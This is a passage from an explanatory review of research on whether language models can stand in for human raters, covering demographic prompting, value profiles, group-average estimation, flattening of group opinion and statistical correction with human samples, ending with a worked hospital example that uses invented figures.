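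It is therefore still unclear which part of training matters. A researcher could find out by testing a model on both tasks after each stage of training, which is possible when the developers publish the intermediate versions.

### Reddit comments and work emails

All the comparisons above between offensiveness and politeness use Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, so we can't tell whether a difference comes from the question or the texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their results may not apply to other texts.

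The emails and the Reddit comments also differ as texts. The emails came from senior managers at Enron, and Pei and Jurgens used a politeness-scoring program to pick more of the less polite ones. According to automatic measures, the rewritten versions are on average 26% longer by word count, 88% more formal and 25% more positive than the originals. The comments are informal and often come from arguments between strangers. A model may link being retired more strongly to how someone reads an office email than to how they read a Reddit comment, whichever rating scale it uses.

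Length is one difference that probably doesn't matter much. Beck and colleagues found that shorter texts change label more often, but the effect is small, with the odds of a change falling by about 1.7% for every 100 extra characters. Pei and Jurgens excluded comments and emails of more than 100 words, so even the largest possible difference in length would change the odds by only about 10%. If each change is one step, GPT-4o and Claude had about 40% higher odds of changing a politeness rating than an offensiveness rating. (Length had the opposite relation to match, since identities helped models predict individual raters more on longer texts.)

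Separating the question from the texts requires rating the same texts on both scales. GPT-4o's existing results fill only two of the four cells.

| | Rated for offensiveness | Rated for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.19 | ? |
| Work emails | ? | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.06 is the sum of three unknown quantities:

0.06 = effect of the question + effect of the texts + effect of combining them.

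If the question causes the difference, rating comments for politeness should produce a shift of about 0.25, and rating emails for offensiveness a shift of about 0.19. If the texts cause it, the two numbers should be swapped. If both of these untested combinations produce a shift of about 0.19, only rating work emails for politeness produces the larger shift, as expected if status affects model ratings mainly in workplace settings.

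The experiment would need texts that vary on both scales. Few ordinary work emails are offensive, so most would get a 1, and the lack of room on the scale could again explain the difference between tasks. Adding hostile emails and friendly comments would help. The researcher could also ask how rude each text is, because a high rating for rudeness is unfavourable, as it is for offensiveness. If shifts were larger for politeness than for rudeness on the same texts, the direction of the scale would be part of the cause.

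Each model would rate every text using a prompt with no identity, an exact repeat of that prompt, a prompt with an identity and a prompt with a placebo. Human raters would see both comments and emails and use both scales, but each rater would use only one scale per text, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Their ratings would also show whether some groups simply prefer high numbers. If ratings change by one step about as often as they do in GPT-4o and Claude, 1,500 texts of each kind would give a standard error of roughly 0.01 points for the effect of the question, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.05 points.

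The rewritten emails already allow a smaller test. Many of them keep the meaning of an original email in the collection but add more thanks, greetings and "please". If identities shift the ratings of the rewritten versions more than those of the originals, models are reacting to the polite wording. If both shift equally, something else about the emails, such as the office setting, is a more likely cause.

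## When can a model stand in for human raters?

A model can stand in for a few human raters when estimating a group's average rating, if researchers check its estimates against a sample of human ratings and correct them if needed. It can't reliably predict one person's rating from demographics, and it tends to understate how much group members disagree.

A model can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. Suppose eight retired people rate an email's politeness as 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A model that answers 3.5 for everyone matches the group's average, but it misses each person's rating by 1 point on average and shows no disagreement. A model that produces the same eight ratings and assigns them to people at random matches both the average and the spread, but its average error for individuals is larger, at 1.25 points.

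### One person's label

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from toxicity labelling. White raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every White rater does so.

In POPQUORN, the gap of 0.29 points between Black and White raters' offensiveness ratings is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings (about 1.04 points). If ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White rater 58% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

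Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographics help to predict individuals' toxicity labels. Their model had a separate final layer for each of 5,002 people, trained on about 22 of that person's labels. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among these groups at random. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

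This experiment tests whether demographics add anything once the model has seen a person's earlier labels. Demographics might still help when the model has never seen a person's labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with DEMO, a collection of five existing datasets that record each rater's age, gender, race and education. They first prompted two versions of Llama 3 without further training. The last two columns show how stating the rater's demographics in the prompt affected the models' scores.

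| Task | Texts | Raters | Labels | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | Same or slightly worse | Slightly better |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | Same or slightly worse | Worse |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | About 3 points better | Slightly better |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | Same or slightly worse | Worse |
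| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | Same or slightly worse | Slightly better |

They then trained the 8B model on each task, giving it the text alone, the text with the rater's demographics, or the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater. When the test used new texts but raters seen in training, demographics improved the score a little on all five tasks. The ID number improved it much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. When the test used new raters, demographics barely improved the score on any task.

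The explanation seems to be that a demographic profile can identify an individual rater, as an ID number would. In the offensiveness panel, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a White man aged 25 to 29 with no more than a high school education. The model can learn that man's rating habits from his profile without learning anything about young White men in general. Consistent with this explanation, demographics helped most with raters whose profile was unique and did not consistently help with the most common profiles.

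People with rare profiles might also have more distinctive experiences, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues acknowledge. Their test with new raters doesn't rule this out, because a model can't learn about a rare profile if nobody in the training data has it. Some tasks also had little training data, with only 183 raters for offensiveness, so the model could have missed a weak relationship. But sentiment had 1,036 training raters and still showed almost no gain.

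### When demographics predict the answer

Demographics are more useful when they are closely related to the answer, as with many political questions. In Hu and Collier's survey experiment, the best models made good use of attributes that explained much of the variation in answers, but often made almost no use of attributes that explained less than 10%. In nine of the ten labelling datasets that Hu and Collier examined, the attributes explain less than 10% of the variation.

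No model beat a regression on the same attributes for any of the 42 combinations of question and attributes. But unlike the models, the regression had the advantage of learning from the respondents' answers. Part of the variation it explained may also be chance, as in the labelling datasets, and no model could recover that part.

Hu and Collier recommend running such a regression on a small set of human answers before paying for a large simulation. They also suggest collecting data on attitudes and habits related to the task, since standard demographics explain so little.

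### Descriptions of a rater's values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces demographics with a written description of what a rater seems to care about. One model writes the description from some of the rater's past ratings, and another uses it to predict the rater's other ratings. A description might mention a high tolerance for offensive language or a dislike of stereotyping.

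They measured how much a description helps by the fall in prediction loss, a score that is low when the model gives a high probability to the rating the person actually chose. The share of information that the description preserves is

(loss with no information − loss with the description) ÷ (loss with no information − loss with the past ratings).

For example, if the three losses are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90, the description preserves 0.07/0.10, or 70%. With descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share was above 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, the safety of chatbot replies and moral judgments. The descriptions also predicted ratings better than demographics did on every dataset that recorded demographics, except the one on political opinions.

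Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into a few types, each with one shared description. On chatbot safety, using two types preserved 60% of the usable information. Raters of one type tolerated offensive language, and raters of the other reacted strongly to it. When they used four types, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. On political opinions, the types largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the model was not given anyone's politics.

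The comparison between descriptions and demographics is uneven because a description requires the person's past ratings on the same task. "High tolerance for offensive language" also comes close to meaning that the person gives low ratings, so some of the benefit may come from knowing how harshly they rate. A simple average of their past ratings would provide that information too. Comparing the descriptions with that average would show how much the values add. The method can extend a rater's work to more texts, but it can't stand in for someone with no past ratings.

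### A group's average

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for using models. They ask a model to estimate a group's ratings rather than play a member of the group. For instance, they ask what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compare the model's estimate with the percentage who did. People can answer the same question about their own group or another, so a fair comparison treats both people and models as estimators of an unknown average.

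If k estimates have the same bias, the same variance V and a correlation γ between their errors, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. People who report their own opinions are an unbiased sample of their group, but their answers vary a lot. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, estimating p from k members' answers gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. A model's estimates hardly vary, so nearly all of its error is bias, and asking it again doesn't help much.

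The test used 120 comments, each rated by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it.

A model can match the accuracy of a few human raters and still make large errors. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. Estimating that percentage by asking three women gives a typical error of √(0.24/3), or 28 percentage points, and asking five gives 22 points. A model with errors of that size can be useful if the alternative is one or two raters per comment, but not for detecting a 5-point gap between men and women.

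Amin and colleagues checked directly whether the estimates capture differences between groups by comparing the estimated gap between two groups with the real gap for each comment. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people estimated their own group, and up to 0.34 for the best model. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for human estimates but only 0.05 to 0.08 for several models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B. For women and non-binary people, neither human nor model estimates were clearly better than chance. Noise lowers the correlations that involve non-binary people, because a percentage based on 15 raters is typically off by about 13 points on a comment that 60% find toxic.

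According to Amin and colleagues, models are most likely to beat people when the group is broad, when the budget allows only a few labels per text, or when the available raters don't belong to the group. People are likely to remain better for narrow, close-knit or rare groups. Some decisions require the affected people to take part, however accurate the model is.

In ratings of chatbot safety, error rose for all 16 models as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because narrower groups contain fewer people and so have noisier averages. But noise can't be the only influence, since several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to young men without a college education.

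Asking a model to reason before answering can also make its estimate worse. Given a comment that called men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment wasn't aimed at non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift", because the model applies its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people react. Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, so it improved accuracy for models whose estimates had been too high and reduced it for those whose estimates had been too low.

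### A group's full spread of ratings

A model can match a group's average rating and still miss the disagreements within the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that models "flatten" groups by giving answers that are too alike. They collected responses from 3,200 people and compared them with those of four models from 2023, for 16 identities. Most questions called for free-text answers, such as one about what it is like to be a woman in American society.

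They attribute flattening to training, which rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that minimises the usual training loss gives each possible answer, even a rare one, a probability that matches its actual frequency. Later training may matter more, since Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite earlier evidence that chat-tuned models put most of their probability on a single answer when the prompt states an identity. In Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's tests, raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely answers more often, reduced flattening but did not remove it. The variety this adds is random, so it can include answers that nobody in the group would give.

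The same study found that models can misportray a group by answering as outsiders imagine its members would. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that this happens because text that names an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members. They did not find misportrayal on labelling tasks such as judging toxicity, where stated identities made little difference to the answers. But models can still exaggerate group differences on these tasks, as instruction-tuned models did with Black raters' offensiveness ratings.

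Data from individual raters can help a model reproduce the spread of human ratings. In Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues' experiment, giving the trained model each rater's ID number brought its distribution of ratings closer to the real one, mainly on texts that people disagreed about. On every task except offensiveness, it then predicted ratings of these texts almost as well as ratings of texts that people agreed on. But the model was tested on raters from its training data, so it had already learned how they rate.

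Sorensen and colleagues simulated panels of 100 raters from written descriptions of raters and used the panels to predict how often two real people would agree about a text. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement. The real agreement rates came from only about five raters per text, so even perfect predictions would have explained well below 100%.

If only the spread of ratings matters, asking the model for it directly may be better. Amin and colleagues cite research in which models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it by playing the group's members one at a time. For example, a prompt could ask what percentage of retired people would choose each of the five politeness ratings.

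### Correcting a model with a human sample

Researchers often check a model against people on one set of questions and then trust it on similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept this for exploratory work, such as finding out whether participants might misunderstand a planned task. They don't accept it as evidence for a claim about people, because the model may have a bias on the new questions that the check did not reveal. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

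The alternative is to use human ratings to estimate the model's error and remove it. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

model's average on all texts + (human average − model's average on the human sample).

Suppose a model labels 50% of a large collection offensive. In a random sample, it labels 52% offensive while people label 33%. The corrected estimate for the collection is 50 + (33 − 52), or 31%. This correction works even if the model is badly wrong, as long as its errors in the sample are typical of its errors elsewhere. A more refined version gives the model's labels less weight when they predict the human ones poorly.

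Mehrotra and colleagues extend this to several groups at once, because a model may have a different error for each group. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, also decides whose ratings to collect:

1. Choose the groups and the quantity to estimate, such as the percentage of comments that each age group finds offensive.
2. Have the model label every text.
3. Collect some human ratings at random. In their tests, this was 100 ratings out of a total budget of 200.
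4. Train a small statistical model to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's demographics.
5. Collect the next batch mostly from the kinds of people for whom the predicted error is large, but leave everyone some chance of selection. Then update the error predictions and repeat. They used three batches.
6. Weight each human rating by 1 divided by its probability of selection, so that groups sampled more heavily don't count for too much. A rating with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, and one with a 40% chance counts 2.5 times.
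7. Calculate the corrected average for each group, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to obtain a 95% confidence interval.

They tested the method on 1,000 ratings from each of POPQUORN's two rating tasks, treating most of the human ratings as unknown. The table shows GPT-5.2's results for three age groups. Error is in percentage points, and coverage is the share of 20 trials in which the interval contained the group's real figure.

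| Method | Politeness, error | Politeness, coverage | Offensiveness, error | Offensiveness, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no identity | 7.5 | 88% | 20.1 | 12% |
| Model, with identity | 7.0 | 93% | 19.7 | 13% |
| Model, with example ratings | 7.5 | 92% | 14.2 | 53% |
| Corrected, random sample | 6.4 | 95% | 3.9 | 95% |
| Corrected, targeted sample | 7.1 | 93% | 6.0 | 95% |

Correction made a large difference on offensiveness, where GPT-5.2 was far off, and little difference on politeness.

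Targeting the sample raised the average error slightly. Mehrotra and colleagues present targeting as a way to help the group that the model serves worst, which here is people aged 50 and over. For this group, targeting lowered the error from 13.6 to 11.2 points on politeness and from 5.6 to 5.2 on offensiveness. With only 20 trials, both differences could easily be due to chance.

The main results also leave out an obvious comparison, averaging the 200 human ratings without the model. Based on a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the average error would then be 4.7 points on offensiveness and 6.3 on politeness. If that is right, the model's labels reduced the error a little on offensiveness and not at all on politeness, and most of the improvement over the uncorrected model came from the human ratings.

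Targeting can help only if the model's error differs between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for such differences in three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and none of their 21 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests. They recommend checking for differences with the first random batch. If the errors are similar, a random sample is simpler and probably more accurate.

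### A procedure for a new task

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 written messages from doctors and wants to know how condescending patients find them, on a scale from 1 to 5. It expects patients under 40 to rate them differently from patients over 60. The numbers below are invented.

The hospital runs a pilot with human raters. It draws 200 messages at random and recruits 60 patients from each age group. Each patient rates 20 messages, so every message receives six ratings per group. Before looking at the results, the hospital decides to use a model only if it is at least as accurate as four patients per message.

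Patients under 40 give an average rating of 2.3, and those over 60 give 2.7. In a regression with baselines for both messages and raters, the standard error of this gap is 0.11, so the gap is probably real. The age gap contributes 0.04 to the variance of the ratings, differences between messages contribute 0.60, and everything else contributes 1.21. Age therefore explains about 2% of the total variation (0.04/1.85). That is too little to predict an individual patient's ratings, so the hospital drops that goal and keeps the goal of estimating group averages.

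The model rates the 200 messages twice with a plain prompt, once with an irrelevant detail added as a placebo, and once with each age group added. Irrelevant details can change ratings as much as identities do, so the hospital records both the size and the direction of the changes from the plain prompt.

| Prompt | Average absolute change | Average signed change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0.06 | 0.00 |
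| Placebo | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Patient under 40 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Patient over 60 | 0.38 | +0.35 |

Neither randomness nor extra words can explain the effect of the prompt for patients over 60, while the prompt for patients under 40 has little more effect than the placebo.

**Measure match by group.** The model's average rating is too high for both groups, whichever prompt it receives.

| | Under 40 | Over 60 |
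|---|---|---|
| Patients' average | 2.30 | 2.70 |
| Model, plain prompt (error) | 2.90 (+0.60) | 2.90 (+0.20) |
| Model, prompt with age group (error) | 2.85 (+0.55) | 3.25 (+0.55) |

With the age groups stated, the model reproduces the gap of 0.40 exactly, but its error for patients over 60 nearly triples. The hospital doesn't need the model to estimate the gap, because it already measured the gap in the pilot. It can subtract 0.60 from every plain rating for patients under 40 and 0.20 for those over 60. Stating the age group is worthwhile only if it also helps the model predict *which* messages each group finds more condescending.

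To test this, the hospital calculates the corrections on half of the pilot data and checks them on the other half, which has different messages and patients. For patients over 60, the corrected ratings typically miss a message's average by 0.67 points with either prompt. Some of that error is noise in the averages, which come from only six patients each. Removing the noise leaves an error of √(0.67² − 1.21/6), or about 0.5 points. One patient's rating typically misses the group's average by √1.21, or 1.1 points, so the model's rating is about as accurate as the average rating from (1.1/0.5)², or nearly five, patients. The result for patients under 40 is similar.

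**Each target needs a separate decision.** To flag messages that either age group is likely to find condescending, the hospital uses the plain prompt with a correction for each group, because the model passes the threshold of four patients and stating an age group in the prompt adds nothing.

The model is hardly worth using to estimate each group's overall average. The pilot's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, and even a perfect model that rated the remaining 9,800 messages would reduce this only to 0.15. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 60 patients per group, so recruiting more patients would help more.

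The hospital also wants to know how much patients disagree. Within each age group, their ratings of the same message have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. When the model plays 60 patients, its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the hospital relies on the human ratings to measure disagreement. The hospital repeats a smaller version of the pilot whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because the corrections apply only to the combination it tested.
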